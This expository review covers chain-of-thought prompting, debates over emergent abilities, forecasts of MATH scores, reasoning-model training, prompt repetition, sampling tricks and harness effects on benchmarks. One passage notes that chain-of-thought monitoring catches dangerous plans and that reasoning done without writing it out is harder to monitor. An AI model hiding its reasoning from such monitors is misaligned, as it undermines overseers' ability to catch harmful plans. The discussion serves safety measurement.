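The argument is more relevant to the claim that written steps only help models above a certain size. If a chain of reasoning fails whenever one step is wrong, exact match will hide most of the progress that smaller models make. There were also few sizes to compare. The original GPT-3's score with the sentence rose from 2.3% at 6.7 billion parameters to 19.0% at 175 billion. No model was tested within that 26-fold gap, so these figures can't show whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

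### Later replies

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, and they explicitly do not rule out that language models can have such abilities. Summaries often omit this qualification. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the objection concerns unpredictability and is not a recommendation to stop using exact match.

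The most direct challenge to the scoring explanation came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compares models by training loss instead of size. The researchers tested copies of models saved at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice exams covering many subjects, the second in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score. All three measures started to improve only after training loss fell below a certain level, so the threshold remained even with the two continuous measures. The researchers proposed calling an ability emergent if it is missing from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

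This contradicts the strongest version of the mirage argument, that every threshold disappears under a continuous score. It doesn't overturn the results on GPT-3's arithmetic or LaMDA's BIG-Bench tasks, which involved other models and tests. Some thresholds may be real and others may come from the scoring, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues allow. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also takes this position. It accepts that a steep curve alone doesn't show a sudden internal change, so it uses continuous measurements, and it still reports discontinuities in small models.

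Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" should mean. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail score but improves steadily under a finer one. The finer score is more useful for predicting when a model will acquire an ability because it gives earlier warning. Pass or fail is often what matters when judging what a model can do now, since a bill with one wrong digit is still wrong. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

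### Beyond arithmetic

*Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, published by Suzgun and colleagues in October 2022, tested whether written steps also help outside mathematics. It used 23 BIG-Bench tasks, now known as BIG-Bench Hard, that range from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Suzgun and colleagues kept only tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. They also required at least 103 examples, no more than three subtasks, and scoring by exact match or multiple choice.

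Hecate He (2022) reported in Synced that chain-of-thought prompting improved the results of all three models in the study by double digits compared with asking for the answer alone. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the study's 23 tasks, OpenAI's instruction-tuned model on 15, and Codex on 17.

These counts are an imperfect measure of the prompt's effect. The researchers chose the tasks because earlier models had failed on them, and a newer model might have beaten the human average on some of them by answering directly. The double-digit improvements are better evidence, since they compare two prompts on the same model. They also show that the prompt helped with more than the school arithmetic that made the method famous. The model mattered too. When all three models wrote out their steps, the best beat the average human rater on seven more tasks than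 the worst.

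## Whether the gains could have been forecast

A forecaster in 2021 had good evidence from the early dialogues and scratchpad experiments that written steps would sometimes beat a request for a bare answer. But that prediction was consistent with a gain of either two points or forty, so it was little help to anyone who needed to know what models would soon be able to do. When someone would find a much better prompt also depended on people as much as on models. Reynolds and McDonell's instruction to split a problem into steps had been in print for 15 months before anyone published its score on MultiArith.

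A set of forecasts about the MATH benchmark is the best test of how well people could judge the size and timing of the gains, because the forecasters had to give numbers and dates.

### The 2021 forecasts on MATH

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released MATH, commissioned the forecasts in August 2021. He recruited people through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Between 60 and 70 people took part, and the contest stayed open until the end of September. They gave a separate probability distribution for the highest score that any model would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

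The best published score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% by the 2022 forecast date.

The contest covered three other benchmarks, and the results for mid-2022 were as follows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) |
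|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The outcomes on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals, but progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

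The contest itself may explain some of the failure. The prize money averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. But forecasters without these handicaps also did badly. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and let them enter any distribution. Minerva's 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given roughly a one-in-four chance of a higher score four years later. Eli Lifland, who had also published a forecast for 2022, thought the true result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the website's limit.

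Google released Minerva on the day the 2022 question closed. If Google had waited a day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

### What produced Minerva's score

Chain-of-thought prompting was only one of several changes that accompanied the jump from 6.9% to 50.3% on MATH. Minerva wrote out its solutions, but it was also larger than any model tried on MATH before, with extra training and a majority vote. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by further training Google's PaLM models on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, preserving the formulas that standard cleaning programs often remove. They gave each model four worked solutions and scored it on MATH, first with one greedy solution per problem and then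 with a vote.

| Parameters | PaLM, one solution (%) | After maths training, one solution (%) | After maths training, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62B | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540B | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

(The vote used 64 samples for the largest model and 256 for the others.)

For the largest model, the mathematical training added 24.8 points and voting added another 16.7. Before that training, the largest PaLM scored only 8.8% with chain-of-thought prompting, so the prompting cannot have added more than 8.8 points. That score was also below the 12.7% forecast.

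Writing out steps may have helped much more after the extra training. A model that has learned to do algebra in writing might still fail when it has to answer immediately, in which case part of the 24.8 points comes from combining the training with the steps. Voting also works far better when the solutions differ. The main results for MATH show that the prompt alone would not have been enough, but they include no direct-answer scores, so they can't separate these effects.

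On GSM8K, by contrast, most of the gain came from written steps and voting. PaLM scored 17.9% without written steps and 56.5% with them. Minerva's mathematical training raised the score only to 58.8%, and a vote over 40 samples raised it to 78.5%. Training on formulas evidently mattered much more for competition problems than for school arithmetic, and even a forecaster who knew exactly how Minerva was built would have needed to know this to predict its scores.

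Lewkowycz and colleagues tested OpenAI's davinci-002 on MATH without training it further, and it scored 19.1%, also well above the forecast. OpenAI was already selling access to the model, so part of the improvement was available before Minerva, but no one had yet published the score.

Memorised solutions seem to explain little of the result. The researchers changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had solved, and found that it did not do clearly better on the originals. They also read its solutions to 100 problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, which is too few to account for much of the rise.

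### What forecasters had to go on in September 2021

Most of what went into Minerva was known, at least in outline, when the contest closed. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried extra training on mathematics and expected that writing out the steps would help better models, and researchers were still building larger models. So forecasters could have foreseen the kind of improvement that followed.

The results available at the time suggested a small gain or none. Hendrycks and colleagues' results on MATH were discouraging for both written solutions and larger models. More favourable measurements of written steps, by Cobbe and colleagues and by Nye and colleagues, came out in the two months after the contest closed, and the majority-vote results followed in March 2022.

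Even with all these figures, a forecaster would have had to guess how the gains would combine. Voting adds little when a model is rarely right, and PaLM was rarely right on MATH before its extra training. Adding up the gains each technique had produced on other models would therefore have given a poor estimate.

A reader who commented on Steinhardt's review suggested a more practical approach. He argued that forecasts for MATH should have covered a wide range, because very few models had been tried on it, and those only with simple methods, so a low score was weak evidence of what was possible. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was speaking with hindsight. He also pointed out that on LAMBADA, an older test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

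The advice is sound, but a forecast this wide is not very informative. A distribution ranging from 7% to 80% would have included the result without giving anyone a reason to expect it.

### Adding up the likely causes

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the best MATH score for June 2023. This time they listed possible improvements and estimated each one. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, published the list in advance, and Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared it with what happened:

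| Possible improvement | Estimated gain (points) | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among samples than voting | 8, perhaps up to 25 | Gained about 10, but broke the contest's rules on training data |
| More mathematical training | About 5 | The record-holder used less than Minerva |
| Better chain-of-thought methods | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | Gained about 8, by Steinhardt's guess |
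| A better-trained model | About 4 | Happened with GPT-4 |
| A larger model | About 2 | Probably happened with GPT-4 |

Steinhardt's median forecast was 73%, and the outcome was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The score came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions. OpenAI did this only to make the solutions easier to divide into steps, but Steinhardt suspects that it also made them more accurate. His estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought methods was roughly right, but partly for the wrong reason, because he had been thinking of better prompts. He had also forgotten that newer models would train on more data.

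The forecast was much better than those of 2021, but it was also easier to make. By July 2022 written steps and voting were public, along with scores for several models, and the group only had to judge how much further these methods would raise scores. People who had not yet taken in the Minerva result still did badly. In a tournament that Karger and colleagues ran that year, generalist forecasters with strong records at first put their 95th percentile for MATH at 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had just reached.

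The outcome also depended on which techniques the rules allowed. Soon after the 2023 question closed, another group reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. A commenter on Steinhardt's review replied that the questions had assumed no calculator, because many competition problems become easy once a program can try every possible answer.

### Measuring a technique in training compute

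Steinhardt's list was specific to one benchmark. A more general approach is to ask how much extra training would have raised the score as much as a given technique does. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores p without the technique and p* with it. If a model without the technique would need computation C′ to score p*, then

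compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique is worth as much on that benchmark as five times the training computation.

Davidson and colleagues measured the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by comparing different sizes of PaLM. Google had trained all of them on the same amount of text, so training computation was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model with written steps beat the 540-billion-parameter model without them, a gain equivalent to about 9 times as much training computation (540/62). On a version of the last-letters task, the 8-billion-parameter model with steps beat the largest model without them, a gain of more than 67 times. Gains on several other tasks were smaller. Davidson and colleagues also estimate that generating an answer with written steps takes up to ten times as much computation.

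The figure for GSM8K is a lower bound. The middle-sized PaLM scored 33.0% with chain-of-thought prompting, while the largest scored 17.9% without it. If direct-answer scores had kept rising at the rate seen between those two sizes, matching 33.0% would have taken about 450 times the middle-sized model's training computation. Matching the largest model's chain-of-thought score of 56.5% would have taken more than 20,000 times the largest model's training computation.

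Numbers this large mostly reflect how slowly the direct-answer scores were rising. If those scores did not rise with scale at all, the gain would be infinite, because no amount of training would match even a one-point improvement from a prompt. Davidson and colleagues warn about this problem, and their estimates for Minerva show it. Assuming a straight-line trend, they put the combined gain from mathematical training and voting at 1,200,000 on MATH but only 6 on GSM8K. They regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

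They also think their figures for chain-of-thought prompting are too high, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. A better-trained version would have scored higher without written steps. When they repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains.

The survey can still help with planning for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Most of the methods it covers, which include tools and fine-tuning as well as prompts, had a gain of more than 5, and many were above 20. Someone who expects the next technique to resemble these could plan for a gain of that size. But the survey covers only methods that worked well enough to publish, often on benchmarks their inventors had chosen. It doesn't show how many attempts failed or which tasks the next success will affect.

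### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Once a technique is known, researchers can better estimate what it will do for future models by comparing existing models' scores on standard benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this with 77 public models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Comparing the models by size or training computation works poorly because some families get much more out of the same computation than others.

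These scores tend to rise and fall together. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduced them to three numbers per model, which captured about 97% of the variation. The first is roughly a model's general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each family, the first number rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. To predict a model's score on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve

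score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here S₁ to S₃ are the model's three numbers, and fitting sets the weights β and the constant α. The function σ is S-shaped. As its input x goes from −4 to 0 in equal steps, the score goes from 1.8% to 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. The early part of the curve looks almost flat but already contains information about the later rise.

The choice of curve can change a forecast greatly. Fitting an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line to GPT-2's lowest and highest MATH scores would lower the model size needed to score 40% from about 10³⁵ parameters to about 10¹⁹. That is still far larger than any model that could be built, so a better curve would not have made the 2021 forecasts accurate.

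To test chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, the researchers fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores with standard exemplars, with written steps, and with a vote over five samples. They left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used to describe each model, so that the test would not be trivial. They fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more computation than Meta's small Llama-2-7B model, then used them to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more.

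Ruan and colleagues report that the curves predicted the stronger models' scores accurately under all three methods, and more reliably than model size or training computation did. The benefit of written steps grew faster with ability than the benefit of voting, and was more closely tied to general knowledge and programming than to common-sense reasoning. A carefully chosen subset of 12 models gave almost the same predictions as all 47, so other researchers could repeat the work with fewer models.

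This is good evidence against the idea that the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on large models is inherently unpredictable. But the researchers could fit a curve to chain-of-thought scores only because they had already run that prompt on dozens of models, and no such scores existed in 2021. The weaker group also included models from 2023, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, which came out after the method was well known and may have been trained on many worked solutions. Predicting from these models is probably easier than it would have been from LaMDA or the smaller versions of GPT-3.

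An evaluator could use the method to estimate how much a known prompt will help the next model, but not the effect of a prompt she has not thought of.

### More recent forecasts

Forecasters have since done better on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the actual results. The median was about right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. It was fairly close on two tests of computer use and software repair. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

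Epoch AI suggests that some people misforecast Cybench scores because they reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Extending the trend would have worked poorly for MATH in 2021, when the few available scores hardly rose. Extrapolation works only if the methods behind past scores keep improving at a similar pace, and a new way of prompting can break that pattern.

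In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026) predicted how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete with 50% reliability by the end of the year. By early March, the prediction already looked clearly too low.

Forecasters do not always underestimate progress. Open Philanthropy, in a 2023 analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cites an earlier review of 64 such questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. None of these comparisons separates the effect of better prompts from that of better models, so they are only indirect evidence about how well anyone can forecast a gain from prompting alone.

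## What prompting still adds once models reason without being asked, 2024 to 2026

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it replies, even when the prompt contains no worked examples and doesn't ask for steps. The launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes this behavior to reinforcement learning, which trained the model to use its chain of thought productively. Other companies soon released models that work the same way. Asking such a model for written steps adds little, because it writes them anyway.

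### From the prompt into training

Reinforcement learning of this kind requires problems with checkable answers, but not worked solutions. In a common version, the model samples several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make the solutions with correct answers more likely. Over many problems, chains of thought that tend to reach correct answers become the model's normal output.

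Separating the reasoning steps from the rest of the output is an older idea. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces it to Galactica, a 2022 science model that put its working between special markers. DeepSeek trained its open R1 models with a reward for marking off their reasoning in a similar way.

According to *Exstill*, a paper from November 2026, every frontier model now reasons, and providers let users set how much. Users therefore no longer need to ask for more steps in the prompt. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

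Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that asking reasoning models to think step by step improved their accuracy little or not at all, but made them take considerably longer to reply. Non-reasoning models gained a little more on average, but their answers became less consistent, and they sometimes missed questions they had got right without the request.

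On medical exam questions, o1-preview scored higher with a plain question than GPT-4 Turbo did with the other methods of 2022. Medprompt, a prompting procedure from Microsoft, finds solved questions similar to the new one, puts them in the prompt with chains of thought written by GPT-4, and takes a majority vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared it with o1-preview on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a plain question, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% with Medprompt, and o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain question.

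That comparison changes the model as well as the prompt, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from trained reasoning. The improvement probably doesn't come from memorised questions, because o1-preview did better on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended. It scored 98.2%, while GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7%, a difference of 15 questions out of 275.

Nori and colleagues then tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Adding five exemplars lowered its MedQA score, and exemplars slightly lowered scores on average across the other benchmarks. A more detailed task description helped marginally. Only the majority vote raised scores on every benchmark. OpenAI advised against using chain-of-thought prompts with o1.

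### Where written steps help at all

Even before reasoning models, writing out steps helped with fewer kinds of tasks than its reputation suggested. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 comparisons.

| Type of task | Average gain from written steps (points) |
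|---|---|
| Symbolic, such as sorting words or tracking objects | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| All other types together | 0.7 |

The last figure is the difference between 56.1% and 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count it as a success because a chain of thought uses more computation, and a fair comparison would give the direct answers the same amount.

Published papers may over-represent tasks on which a method looks good, so the researchers also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but there was almost no gain on questions about everyday life and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

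The researchers split mathematical and logical problems into planning a solution and carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying out the plan. Models did better still when they wrote the plan in a formal language and passed it to a program to solve. An ordinary calculator or logic solver outperforms chain-of-thought prompting on many of the problems where such prompting works best.

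The gain of 66.9 points measures how much a model's score drops when it is told not to write out steps. The chat models of 2024 usually wrote out steps anyway, so Sprague and colleagues had to tell them to answer immediately, and checked that the answer came early in the output. Someone who typed the problem into the same model with no instruction would already get most of the benefit.

### How much a model can do without writing

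Direct answers have also improved. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. Their prompts and output restrictions prevented the models from writing any reasoning before an answer. For each question, they estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. They fitted a curve to each model's success rate to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

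For GPT-5.5 that length is about three minutes. Across the series it has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve a question. On that scale GPT-5.5 can solve questions that need about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days.

They measure this mainly for safety. Developers read chains of thought to catch dangerous plans, and a model that can do more reasoning without writing it out is harder to monitor. The result also shows that direct answers to multi-step problems were improving slowly with scale in 2021, when they seemed barely to improve.

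Performance with written reasoning has improved much faster. Earlier work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks models could complete doubled every 182 days when they could write as much as they liked. At these two rates, task length would grow about 15-fold in four years without written steps and about 260-fold with them. The comparison is rough because the two series use different tasks. Still, Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. Written steps have become more valuable over this period, even though prompting models to produce them now makes almost no difference.

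Several choices in the study affect the three-minute figure. Where the researchers had no human times, they ran small trials or used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. They also dropped any question that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts. Some benchmarks test recall more than reasoning. Reasoning models may also do worse than they could when told to answer immediately, because this is so unlike their training, so the researchers call their result a lower bound.

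Ryan Greenblatt made a separate measurement for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, using only competition mathematics. He estimated that without a chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.5 can solve problems that take a typical contestant up to 3.5 minutes, and that this length doubles every nine months. He had Opus 4.5 estimate the contestants' times, and cautions that real human times would be better. He also found that the model did substantially better when the prompt repeated the problem.

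### Repeating the question

It is surprising that repeating the prompt helps, since the second copy contains no new information. The likely reason is that each token a language model processes can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. If a prompt lists the answer options before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. In a second copy, every part of the prompt can draw on the full first copy.

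In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) of Google tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used seven benchmarks and ran the three multiple-choice ones twice, with the question before or after the options, for 70 tests in all. When they asked the models not to reason, repeating the prompt won 47 tests and lost none. They counted any difference with a p-value below 0.1 as a win or a loss. This threshold is lenient, but chance alone would produce only three or four wins.

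The largest gains came on tasks invented to test repetition. In one, the model has to give the 25th name in a list of 50, and repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the content of the second copy mattered in these tests.

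The advantage of repeating the prompt nearly vanished when the researchers told the models to think step by step. Repetition then improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no clear difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because a model that reasons in writing often begins by restating the question. They note that models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to do this. Repeating the prompt therefore seems to supply something that a chain of thought already includes.

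Small changes to prompt repetition can remove its benefit. Leviathan and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which repeating only the question, without the rest of the prompt, brought no gain.

Greenblatt's results suggest that newer models can sometimes benefit from extra text that contains no reasoning. In another post for Redwood Research, he tested models on questions that require combining two or three facts, without letting them write out any reasoning. Adding filler after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, greatly improved the performance of the most capable models. Repeating the question worked about as well.

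Earlier models showed no such effect. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with direct answers on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. The paper notes that this might not hold for larger models. Filler did help the strongest models of late 2025 in Greenblatt's tests, although his questions also differ from those benchmarks.

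### Sampling better answers from a base model

A base model has been trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions or reason. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives such a model new abilities or mostly makes its better answers more likely. If the second view is right, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce some of the same improvement without further training.

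Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling. If the model gives a whole solution x the probability p(x), the method aims to draw solutions in proportion to

p(x)^α, with α greater than 1

Power sampling favours solutions that have a high probability as a whole. Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it adjusts probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can write only three solutions. One begins with token A and has a probability of 44%, and the other two begin with token B and have 28% each. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 44% and 56%, and rescales them, so the chance of the most likely solution falls to 38%. Power sampling with α = 2 squares and rescales the probabilities of the complete solutions, which raises that chance to 55%.

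Nobody can list every possible solution, so the program approximates. It writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps the new version or returns to the old one, with a probability that depends on how likely the model finds each. Karan and Du repeat this ten times for every block of 192 tokens, with α = 4. On MATH-500, the 500-problem subset of MATH, the results were as follows:

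| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Phi-3.5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 | 40.0 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 | 47.8 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 | 50.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH problems | 78.5 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on both Qwen models and beat it on Phi, where reinforcement learning had hardly helped. But on all three models, lowering the temperature alone produced more than three-fifths of the gain over ordinary sampling, and power sampling added another 3 to 8 points. It also generates almost nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reported similar accuracy from a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

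The gain disappeared on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on two Qwen3 base models and one Llama model. It scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher on MATH-500 than sampling at temperature 0.6. On AIME, the high-school competition, they tested only the Qwen models and found no consistent gain. On the 2024 problems, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, scored 16.67% with power sampling, 20.00% with greedy decoding and 26.67% after reinforcement learning. The first two scores differ by only one problem out of 30. With the smaller model, power sampling raised the share of responses that hit the token limit before reaching a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

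### Two tokens at the start of an answer

A simpler change to a base model had a larger effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the answer and let the model write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B rose from 72% to 87% when it had to begin with "Alright" and a comma.

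This is close to what Kojima and colleagues did in 2022, when they began the answer with "Let's think step by step", except that the new openings contain no instruction. The researchers found them without an answer key. They took the model's 20 most likely openings, sampled 16 solutions after each on 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose solutions most often agreed on the final answer. For Olmo, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500.

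Longer answers do not explain the gain. The cue lengthened Olmo's answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings led to answers about twice as long as the cue's and scored lower than no cue at all.

The training data seems to explain this. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's training. To test this explanation, Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated a short version of the training. Answers that began with "Chicken" were right 2.4% of the time with the original data and 37.2% of the time with the edited data, close to the 38.3% for "Okay".

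They did the same with an instruction, changing "step by step" to "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game. The model then scored 17% with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" and 15% with "Think step by step". In models like this one, an instruction can work because similar words preceded reasoning in the training text, whatever the words mean. It is less certain that this explains why the prompts of 2022 worked, because Olmo's data contained many synthetic reasoning examples with the same opening, and OpenAI has not published what text-davinci-002 was trained on.

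The researchers also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-14B's cue did not improve its programming. On 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the opening "Alright" raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.00% to 13.23%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised it to 19.32%.

These experiments also help explain why reasoning models need no cue. Reinforcement learning raised the probability that Olmo would start with its helpful opening from 14% to 65%, so training had done much of what a prompt would otherwise do. The rest of the benefit on AIME came from later tokens. Zhang and colleagues had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

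### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest recent score gap on a leading model came from the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The software, called a harness, shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model can see of its own history.

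In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing the early parts.

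| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores under the two harnesses are 37 points apart, and the higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The improvement came from what the software let the model keep, not from a better-worded request.

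OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

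The harness somewhat resembled the bare-answer benchmarks of 2021, although it let a model write its reasoning and then deleted most of it before the next move. Lost reasoning can't fully explain the difference in scores, because Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of the difference.

ARC Prize used a plain harness to compare every company's models under the same conditions. OpenAI replied that it trains and sells its models with these features switched on, so a test without them measures a product nobody uses. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize published Astra's results under both harnesses and now plans to report both for other models.

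Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. News reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7%. About 55 points of the reported 92-point gap therefore remain when both models use the same harness.

### A one-time correction, or surprises in new places

One interpretation of these results is that the large prompting gains of 2022 came from correcting a single mistake, asking for answers without reasoning, and that companies then built the correction into training. On this view, most later tricks make the same correction on a smaller scale. Repeating the question and adding filler help models that are not allowed to reason in writing, and a good opening makes a base model do what a reasoning model already does. Someone who uses a finished reasoning model gets most of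 these gains without special prompting.

The evidence supports this fairly well for the wording of prompts, at least on questions with a single right answer. It is weaker for models with long training in reasoning, because the 28 tests in which repetition barely mattered mostly used ordinary models told to think step by step.

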